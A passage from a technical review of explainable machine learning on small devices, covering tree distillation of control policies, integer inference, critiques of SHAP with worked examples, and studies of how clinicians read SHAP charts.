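Once a tree performs as well as the network, a developer can run the tree instead of the network. The path through the tree is then the actual computation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful and the developer doesn't need to calculate attributions with TreeSHAP. Any mistake the tree made in copying the network now appears as worse control, which the developer can measure without knowing what the network would have done.

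Measuring it properly takes more than an average score, as the cart-pole failures show. The tree may also drive the machine differently from the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project by Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), a tree with up to seven tests per path balanced a simulated pendulum in all 50 trials, each 1,000 steps long. But where the network varied its force smoothly, the tree switched rapidly between a limited set of fixed forces, which could wear out a real motor. Al-Tamari and Kadour say the pole swung within about 0.5 radians of upright, yet their trials end when it reaches 0.209 radians, so one of these figures must be wrong.

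Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that converting a network into a tree can lose much of the network's performance. Their alternative, SYMPOL, trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher network to imitate, so people read the same tree that was optimized for reward. SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes.

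If the network performs much better than the tree, the device can keep using the network for control and run the tree alongside it. At every step, the device can compare their actions and withhold the tree's explanation when they differ. This catches the obvious failures but misses cases where the two choose the same action for different reasons.

### Trees on small processors

A decision tree needs only a few comparisons to make a prediction, and these don't require decimal arithmetic. *InTreeger* (Bart, Endres Forlin and colleagues, 2025) converts forests of decision trees into programs that use only whole numbers. To test a threshold, the program compares the bits of two decimal numbers as if they were integers. It also stores each probability as a large integer. In a forest of ten trees, for example, 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 2³² / 10, or 322,122,547 after rounding down. The predictions matched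 those of the ordinary version on every test example.

On a Raspberry Pi, a forest of 50 decision trees made 14.5 million predictions in 7.79 seconds with integer arithmetic and 19.36 seconds with floating-point arithmetic, or 0.54 and 1.34 microseconds per prediction. The integer version used about 21% less energy. This forest sorts inputs into seven classes, and the gain was much smaller for a task with two classes.

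Bart and colleagues also ran 30 trees on a 16 MHz microcontroller, where the program took up about 43 KB. They report 0.6 seconds and 7.2 million instructions per prediction, which seems too high because 30 trees with at most five tests each need no more than 150 comparisons. They repeated the prediction 10,000 times, so 0.6 seconds is probably the total for all the repetitions, which would mean that one prediction took about 60 microseconds.

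Storage isn't much of an obstacle for a single tree either. At seven bytes per test and one per action, each drone's tree of about 1,800 tests would occupy 14 KB. The Arduino Uno R4 Minima, a common board that Herrmann and colleagues use as an example, has 256 KB of storage.

Small neural controllers are also fast, so speed alone is not a reason to choose a tree. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports 93 microseconds per run on a real drone's flight controller. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports energy use of 0.25–3.67 microjoules per run on a 128 MHz microcontroller.

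Other kinds of interpretable model can use chips designed for neural networks. In *A Performance Study of Deep Neural Network Representations of Interpretable ML*, Schauer, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) studied models that extract meaningful features from a sensor signal, select the most useful ones and apply a simple formula. They rewrote these steps as neural-network layers, without retraining, and tested the result on two single-board computers with data from a hydraulic system. The rewritten version cut prediction time by up to 80% compared with ordinary C++ code, at the lowest precision and with a 0.4% loss of accuracy. Using the boards' AI accelerators increased the reduction to 94%. The study did not include decision trees, which rely on branching, and these chips handle branching less well than matrix arithmetic.

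### Should the model be interpretable from the start?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin says, users can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%, so they can't trust any of them.

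A device that runs both models can detect when their outputs differ. Rudin also points out that a surrogate can match the original model's outputs while using different features, which is harder to address. In her example, a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could make the same predictions from race and wrongly suggest that the original model uses it.

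Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes banning opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

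Rudin's main examples are risk scores and failure predictions, and control can be harder. The running robot lost 4% of its score even with a tree of 9,757 nodes. For the drones, limiting the trees to ten tests per path cut agreement from 97.9% to 91.2%. Rudin notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. An engineer can follow one path of 15 tests through a drone's tree but can't take in all 1,800. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts that lead to collisions, which have 8–15 nodes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that VIPER scales poorly to tasks with many inputs or continuous actions.

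A better method might find smaller trees, so these results don't rule out good interpretable controllers. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that no single type of interpretable controller offers the best balance across tasks, so a developer would have to try several.

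Proof that no such model exists is therefore a nearly impossible standard to meet. A more practical rule would require developers to build the best interpretable model they can and report how much performance it loses, especially on dangerous cases. The heart monitor would be a good candidate, since its 40 features are mostly named measurements. Each of its 1,450 trees is readable, but there are far too many to read together, and the monitor misses 7.5% of abnormal beats. If a single small tree missed only slightly more, there would be little reason to use 1,450.

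## When exact Shapley values mislead

Critics of SHAP argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead, because they can be nonzero for a feature that plays no part in a decision and zero for one that does. Earlier sections judged low-compute estimates by their distance from the exact values, so an estimate with no error would count as perfect even if it misled in this way. The criticism matters because many devices will keep running models that are too large to read, and Shapley values remain a common way to explain them.

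### An alarm with two sensors

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs. The paper presents it only as a formula, but it behaves like an alarm with two sensors, A and B, and two settings, a mode and a selector. In mode 0, the alarm sounds only if both sensors fire. In mode 1, it sounds only if the selected sensor fires, which is A when the selector is 0 and B when it is 1. The table gives the output for all 16 input combinations, with 1 for an alarm.

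| Sensors firing | Mode 0, selector 0 | Mode 0, selector 1 | Mode 1, selector 0 | Mode 1, selector 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose neither sensor fires and both settings are 1. The alarm stays silent, and an operator wants to know why.

Huang and Marques-Silva instead use a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever the values of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Two such sets guarantee no alarm here: silence from both sensors, and silence from sensor B with the selector at 1. Both sensors and the selector are therefore relevant, and the mode is irrelevant.

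Counterfactuals give the same answer. The smallest changes that would set off the alarm are B firing, or A firing while the selector switches to 0, and neither involves the mode.

Huang and Marques-Silva compute the Shapley values by treating all 16 inputs as equally likely and averaging the output over the unknown features. The next table gives this average for every set of known features.

| Known sensors | No settings known | Mode known | Selector known | Both settings known |
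|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| A | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four features, the Shapley weights are 1/4 when no other feature or all three others are known, and 1/12 otherwise. Each sum goes down the rows twice, first with the other setting unknown and then with it known:

- mode: 1/4 × 1/8 + 1/12 × (1/8 + 1/8 + 0) + 1/12 × (1/8 + 1/4 + 0) + 1/4 × 0 = 1/12
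- selector: 1/4 × 0 + 1/12 × (1/8 − 1/8 + 0) + 1/12 × (0 + 1/4 − 1/4) + 1/4 × 0 = 0

The irrelevant mode has a Shapley value of 1/12, while the relevant selector has a value of 0. The mode's value is positive because alarms are more common in mode 1 across all inputs, although the mode makes no difference while both sensors are silent. The selector's value is 0 because its effects cancel. Pointing it at B makes an alarm more likely if we know only that A is silent, and less likely by the same amount if we know only that B is silent.

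In another of their examples, the irrelevant feature has the largest value of all. Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that functions with the alarm's pair of faults exist for every even number of features from four upwards. The proof guarantees only two such functions among the 65,536 possible with four yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched small functions exhaustively in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and found such problems fairly common. Neither result shows how often these problems occur in models trained on real data.

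### A different question, or a wrong answer?

One reply is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. SHAP measures how each feature moves the average output, and setting the mode to 1 raises that average from 3/8 to 1/2. The result is also consistent with Shapley's rules, which require a value of zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features, because the mode adds something to several.

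*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this objection by pointing to the claims people have made for the method. An influential early paper on Shapley explanations said that the values would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The selector is a clear exception. The objection therefore defends the mathematics, but not the way people usually read a SHAP chart. An operator who sees a zero beside the selector will probably conclude that it didn't matter.

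*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in models whose output changes smoothly, so jumps in the output and yes-or-no inputs did not cause them. The paper also quotes a 2025 defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik, which cites its wide use and its contributions to discoveries published in leading journals. That is some evidence that SHAP is useful for generating hypotheses that scientists can then test, but little evidence that it is useful for explaining an alarm that someone must act on at once.

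### Corrected scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the problem to the average output, the quantity to which the Shapley formula is applied. They keep the formula but replace the average output with a score of 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. For the silent alarm, a set is sufficient if it contains sensor B and at least one of sensor A and the selector. When the features are added in random order, B completes a sufficient set two-thirds of the time, and A and the selector each do so one-sixth of the time.

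| Feature | Relevant? | Exact SHAP value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| Sensor B | yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mode | no | 1/12 | 0 |
| Selector | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

The corrected scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, but they don't show the direction of each feature's effect. A set of features that guarantees the prediction for all but one of a billion inputs still scores 0, even if that one input could never occur. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for some types of model whose exact SHAP values are quick to calculate, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

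*The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore presents nuSHAP, a version that estimates the scores. It samples random orders of the features and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only against a stored collection of inputs and outputs. In the 2026 tests by Létoffé and colleagues, nuSHAP took 1.5–4.5 seconds on average for ten tabular datasets, while SHAP took between a few hundredths of a second and 28 seconds.

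Létoffé and colleagues also compared the top five features under the two methods, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average score ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower data, which has only four features. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. A low overlap also can't show which ranking is more useful.

Limited storage on a small device would bring back the original problem. Suppose the two-sensor alarm stores only one comparison example, in which both sensors fire and the settings are the same. Knowing either sensor's reading is then enough to rule that example out, so A and B score 1/2 each and the selector scores 0 again.

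A correction that takes less computation applies ordinary SHAP to the yes-or-no question of whether the model gives the same output as it did for this input. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on six small decision trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, and the altered version never did. The correction wouldn't help the two-sensor alarm, because its output is already yes or no.

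Another option is to credit features in groups, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. This suits the selector, which matters here only in combination with sensor A.

### The same prediction against four references

Averaging over all possible inputs is one choice of background data, but a device with little memory may only have room for a few stored examples. A regression tree from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* shows how much Shapley values can depend on these examples. The tree has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1.

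For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and changing the second feature alone does not affect it. The table shows the exact Shapley values against each possible reference. Against (0, 0), for example, the first feature adds 1.5 if it is added before the second and −0.5 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5.

| Reference | Output for the reference | First feature | Second feature |
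|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | average 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

A device that stored one reference could report that the first feature raised the output, lowered it or had no effect, depending on which reference it was. With two references drawn at random, the device's value for that feature would differ from the four-reference value in five cases out of eight. With 100, the typical error would be only about 0.035, but the value would approach zero even though no other feature can change this prediction.

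*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave more stable values and rankings, and recommends using as many examples as is practical. It tested only one dataset and one neural network. For the heart monitor, 100 reference heartbeats with 40 features would take about 16 KB, which might fit on the chip. Computing time would be a bigger problem, because sampling 1,000 sets of features would take more than 13 minutes with all 100 references, compared with 8 seconds for one.

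Linear models avoid the storage problem. Each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the gap between its value and the background average, so storing one average record is enough. SHAP values still depend on the choice of background. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a linear model against a record of zeros and against 100 random points between 0 and 10, and gets drastically different values. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 3 and a value of 4 would get 12 points against zero but −3 against an average of 5.

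The designer has to choose whether the lost-pulse alarm compares its wearer with people who are awake or asleep, and state that choice with the explanation. Adding examples reduces random variation, but it doesn't show which comparison is right.

### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

People often use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this can fail completely.

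In this example, a risk score depends only on heart rate. A patient with a heart rate of 100 beats per minute has a score of 50, and the single reference heart rate is 60. Because heart rate is the only feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference between the patient's score and the reference score. Three possible models follow.

| Model | Score near 100 beats per minute | Score at 60 | Attribution to heart rate |
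|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises by 1 point per beat | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | falls by 1 point per beat | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | rises by 1 point per beat | 80 | −30 |

A nurse wants to know whether a slightly lower heart rate would reduce the score. It would under model 1 but not under model 2, even though both models give the same attribution. Models 1 and 3 behave identically near the patient's heart rate but give opposite attributions.

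The theorem makes this general, under three conditions:

- **The attribution method.** Its values add up to the gap between the output and the background average. If the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets what its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- **The model.** It comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
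- **The background data.** They include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

One can then change a model far from the input to give the attribution any chosen value, without changing how the model behaves near the input. No rule for reading the attribution can therefore be guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to detect a rising score at least 90% of the time, its guaranteed detection rate for a falling score is at most 10%. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" at random 90% of the time would do just as well.

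This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The SHAP values were sampled estimates, so sampling error may explain some of SHAP's failures.

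### Asking the model directly

Where the model is smooth, the gradient correctly predicts how the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. It is useless for the heart monitor's decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses such gradients as an example of an explanation that is nontrivial but uninformative to the user.

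Changing the input and running the model again is a more dependable check. One run can answer the nurse's question about one particular heart rate. Checking whether any change within a range would matter takes more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five random tests of one feature would find such an effect about 92% of the time. Testing ten features together would take roughly 20,000 runs to succeed more than 90% of the time, or nearly three minutes at the heart monitor's speed.

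The formula doesn't cover decision trees, because their outputs jump. But LightGBM by default sorts each feature's values into at most 255 intervals, and the output can't change within an interval. If the heart monitor kept that setting, testing every interval of one feature would take its chip about two seconds and show for certain whether changing that feature alone could reverse the decision.

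### When methods disagree

An engineer can check an explanation against one from another method, but the two may disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network that predicts criminal risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can't explain this, because with seven features it could use all 128 sets and get exact values.

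Disagreement was worse for a network that sorts news sentences by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001.

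Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Under model 2 in the heart-rate example, the gradient is −1 and the Shapley value is 30. The gradient is negative because a slightly higher heart rate would lower the score, and the Shapley value is positive because the score is higher than it would be at 60 beats per minute. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two methods can use the same unsuitable reference.

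Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring a property such as fidelity.

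### Five kinds of error

An attribution on an edge device can go wrong in five ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Too few feature sets, orders or points | More model runs |
| Learned-explainer error | A trained network outputs poor values for some inputs | Better training, or sampling for doubtful inputs |
| Arithmetic error | Rounding or approximate multipliers | Higher precision |
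| Choice of background data | References that are too few or unsuited to the comparison | A larger or more suitable set, stated with the explanation |
| Wrong question answered exactly | The reader wants to know something the value doesn't measure | A direct test of the model |

It can be hard to tell whether a misleading explanation comes from the exact Shapley values or from errors in estimating them. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that, on average, 47% of the inputs SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network. The cause is probably sampling error, which more model runs would reduce. An input that never affects the output adds nothing to any set of features, so its exact Shapley value is zero when SHAP fills in absent features from background data.

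Comparing a device's Shapley values with exact ones from a server can reveal errors caused by sampling, a learned explainer or arithmetic. If both use the same background data, the comparison can't reveal that the data is unsuitable. It also can't show that the reader needed a different kind of answer.

These other problems can be much larger. In the lost-pulse alarm, 200 draws of expected gradients leave a typical error of about 1.6 points in the value for stillness, while replacing the awake reference with a sleeping one changes that value by 31 points. Running the model with the wrist moving gives a score of 16 and no alarm. If the device has time for one more calculation, that run would be more useful than another draw.

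## Whether clinicians understand SHAP charts

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead a clinician who misunderstands what it measures. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because most studies measure whether clinicians accept the AI's advice or like the chart, not whether they understand it.

### Sixty-three clinicians and a blood order

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how explanations affect clinicians' willingness to take an AI's advice about blood products before surgery. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed such products. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six cases, and the order of the formats varied so that practice or tiredness would not favour one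 of them.

The experiment measured acceptance as the "weight of advice":

> weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order four units of blood, the AI recommends two, and the surgeon settles on three. The surgeon has moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means the clinician adopted it completely.

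| Average score | Advice only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (8–40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8–40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The formula for the weight of advice doesn't include the correct number of units. If a surgeon correctly planned to give four units but switched to two on the AI's advice, the weight would be 1, the highest score, for full acceptance, and the patient would get too little blood. Acceptance isn't evidence of understanding either, since a clinician may follow advice just because the explanation sounds competent.

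The usability answers give a hint about this. Participants said they would use the system more often with the fuller explanations and felt more confident using it. But they didn't feel they had less to learn before they could use it, and they rated it no less complex, though its complexity rating was already low.

The effect also varied between groups. Faculty, the most senior participants, gave the bare advice a weight of 0.34, which rose to 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. In surgical departments the weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, which did not differ statistically significantly. These subgroups are small, so the contrast may be due to chance.

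No format presented the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart. The text alone might have been just as persuasive, in which case the device could skip the chart.

### What people said they understood and what they could answer

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) asked people how well they understood explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and then tested their understanding. The study compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and reports how much the predicted risk changes.

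One invented patient is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, the risk would be 30.8 percentage points lower. If she were 40 instead of 65, it would be 28.7 points lower. The six Occlusion-1 values shown add up to 108 points, more than three times the risk, because the features reinforce one another and the method counts their joint effects repeatedly. A reader can therefore subtract any one of these values from the risk, but not two or more together. SHAP values can be added together, but subtracting one from the risk doesn't give the risk without that feature.

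The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each saw two cases with a SHAP chart and two with an Occlusion-1 explanation. Half the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and half saw it as text. Every explanation came with a short guide to reading the numbers. Participants rated their understanding from 0 to 10, then, on a new page, chose which of four descriptions matched the percentages they had just seen.

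| Result | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, SHAP chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Chose the right description, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right description, Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

The last two rows give approximate percentages, converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues report. Guessing would give 25%. Neither group did reliably better than that on SHAP, although both groups' average ratings were above the middle of the scale. Only the students did better than chance on Occlusion-1, and the difference between the two methods was not significant.

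Members of the public rated their understanding about a point higher when the same Occlusion-1 values were presented as sentences rather than as a chart, while the students rated the two formats about equally. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in text because they could not find a simple wording that would represent it fairly.

The test was probably too strict. One of the wrong options described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. This is close to correct for SHAP, whose values divide up the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline, so someone could choose it and still have a useful idea of the chart.

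Clinicians did far better in another test, reported in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026). Thirty clinicians, half of them nurses, viewed cases from real patients on the display of a tool that detects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, or 98%. In every assessment, they said the values improved their understanding of how the tool reached its result, and all 30 preferred the display with them.

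This is the best evidence that clinicians can read SHAP values, but it isn't independent. Several of the researchers who produced it also developed the tool, which Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues present in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*.

The gap between 98% and near-chance scores probably reflects differences in the questions as well as the participants. In the QCancer experiment, 86% of the medical students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four cases. So people can usually identify the longest bar but have much more trouble explaining what its length means.

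### Liking the chart

Interviews show that clinicians can prefer an explanation that confuses them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed each of them the same patient's risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, as predicted from seven blood measurements. The prediction came with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule with two conditions.

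Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which several said they could take in quickly. Fourteen said the chart helped them understand the prediction, but seven, including at least six of those fourteen, showed some confusion about it. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation from the interviewer usually cleared this up, which suggests that a short legend or tutorial would help. Six participants also misread the counterfactual table, thinking its three alternative scenarios showed the same patient at three points in time.

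Ten participants said the SHAP chart matched their clinical experience, but this is a weak reason to trust it. A chart that faithfully explains a faulty model should look wrong to a cardiologist, and the interviews used only one case, which two experienced cardiologists had already checked for plausibility.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP with a local surrogate tree and a Bayesian network, which represents the probable links between variables as a diagram. Ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and the AI's prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

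Clinicians preferred SHAP overall, but preferences differed by specialty. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the mental flow charts emergency doctors use. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same patients rarely agreed on how good an explanation was.

Two of the clinicians talked through their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could time them. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, 20–30 on the network and more than 30 on the tree. Talking probably slowed them down. Even so, 17 seconds is far longer than the heart monitor's chip would probably need to calculate the values, and it is two-thirds of the time a wearable defibrillator gives its wearer to respond.

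The Pavia clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This can't be attributed to SHAP, because they saw all three explanations before answering. The predictions were also "wrong" only in the sense that they differed from the hospital's decisions during the pandemic. Still, the result shows that clinicians can find an explanation clear and helpful without noticing an error in the prediction.

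A larger study also found a preference for attributions. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate attributions, counterfactuals and rules for five synthetic patients at high risk of deterioration. The attributions came from integrated gradients instead of SHAP. Participants rated the attributions easiest to understand, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant in a final questionnaire.

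Brown and colleagues also asked participants to list the five features they thought most important, and let them revise the list after each explanation. Participants made an average of 0.81 changes after an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Attributions therefore influenced how clinicians thought about the patient, but the study did not test whether the revised lists were better.

### From attribution to treatment

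The most dangerous misreading is to treat an attribution as advice about the patient. In the lost-pulse example, SHAP attributes the alarm partly to the wearer's stillness. Moving the wearer's wrist would silence the alarm but wouldn't restart the heart. A SHAP value describes how the model uses an input. It doesn't show whether the input caused the patient's condition or whether changing it would help.

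People readily make this mistake. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, one participant in a health task said that an attribution shows the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". Researchers make it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists causal claims from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. The earlier heart-rate example shows how wrong that last claim can be.

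Four of the German participants also said that SHAP could help them work out treatment steps, and six said the same of the counterfactuals. One cardiologist thought the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another saw a danger in the table's suggestion that a higher haemoglobin level would lower the predicted risk, because it might prompt somebody to give an unnecessary blood transfusion. The internist objected that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. Several participants considered it the most important measurement.

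Some actions prompted by a SHAP chart are reasonable. One cardiologist said that a chart might lead him to investigate anaemia, and tests can show whether the patient has it. Choosing a transfusion because it would lower the model's score is a mistake, because it treats the patient without first checking for anaemia.

The wording of an explanation can encourage the error. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave 4.2 out of 5 to statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and one praised them as actionable guidance for counselling patients. The model supports only the narrower claim that its predicted risk would be lower for a patient with lower cholesterol.

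Tešić and Hahn (2022) measured this effect in two experiments with 364 lay people. Counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions changed participants' beliefs about what causes what in the real world, although the predictions gave no grounds for the change. A notice that AI systems capture correlations, which aren't necessarily causal, weakened the effect. This is encouraging because a device needs almost no computation to display such a notice, but doctors may respond differently from lay people.

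*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) would make the provider responsible for preventing misreadings. An explanation would come with a card stating what a reader may conclude from it. For a refused loan, the card states that the advice to save more holds for any amount above a given level, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision. The provider has to calculate these limits from the model. For a medical alarm, a device could look up these limits or test them with extra model runs, as in the previous section.

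### When two explanations conflict

Clinicians may also have to interpret two explanations that disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about this. The AI predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will trigger a deterioration alert. In two scenarios, participants saw the three main factors that each of two explanation methods gave for a prediction. In one, only one method listed the vital sign that later triggered the alert, and in the other, both listed it but ranked it differently.

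The disagreement did not worry most participants, as long as the prediction was right. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, taking into account everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation wasn't great. Three others warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them.

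This is a sensible response to an alert that only prompts a visit to the bedside. A device that acted on the explanation, for instance by choosing which drug to suggest, would need to meet a stricter standard. One senior doctor said he would trust the tool to list patients for him to see but not to choose drugs or doses.

The study has two limitations. Every prediction in it was correct, but on a real ward nobody knows whether a prediction is correct when the alert sounds. The researchers also judged the explanations by whether they named the vital sign that later triggered the alert. The model could have predicted the alert from a different sign, so an explanation that failed this test might still have described the model faithfully.

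Twelve participants also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, much as the data scientists in the study by Krishna and colleagues often relied on intuition. This does little harm when the model is sound, but if the model relies on a spurious pattern, a clinician choosing between two explanations would tend to prefer the one that doesn't show that pattern.

### Putting SHAP into clinical words

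Explanations are reliably more popular when they are translated into clinical language. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts gave their highest ratings to charts that grouped SHAP values by symptom and added a short written summary. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that text tailored to the context made lay people feel they understood more, while experts saw little difference between tailored and generic text and preferred short text. The 12 cardiologists who read the heart monitor's reports also mostly approved of them.

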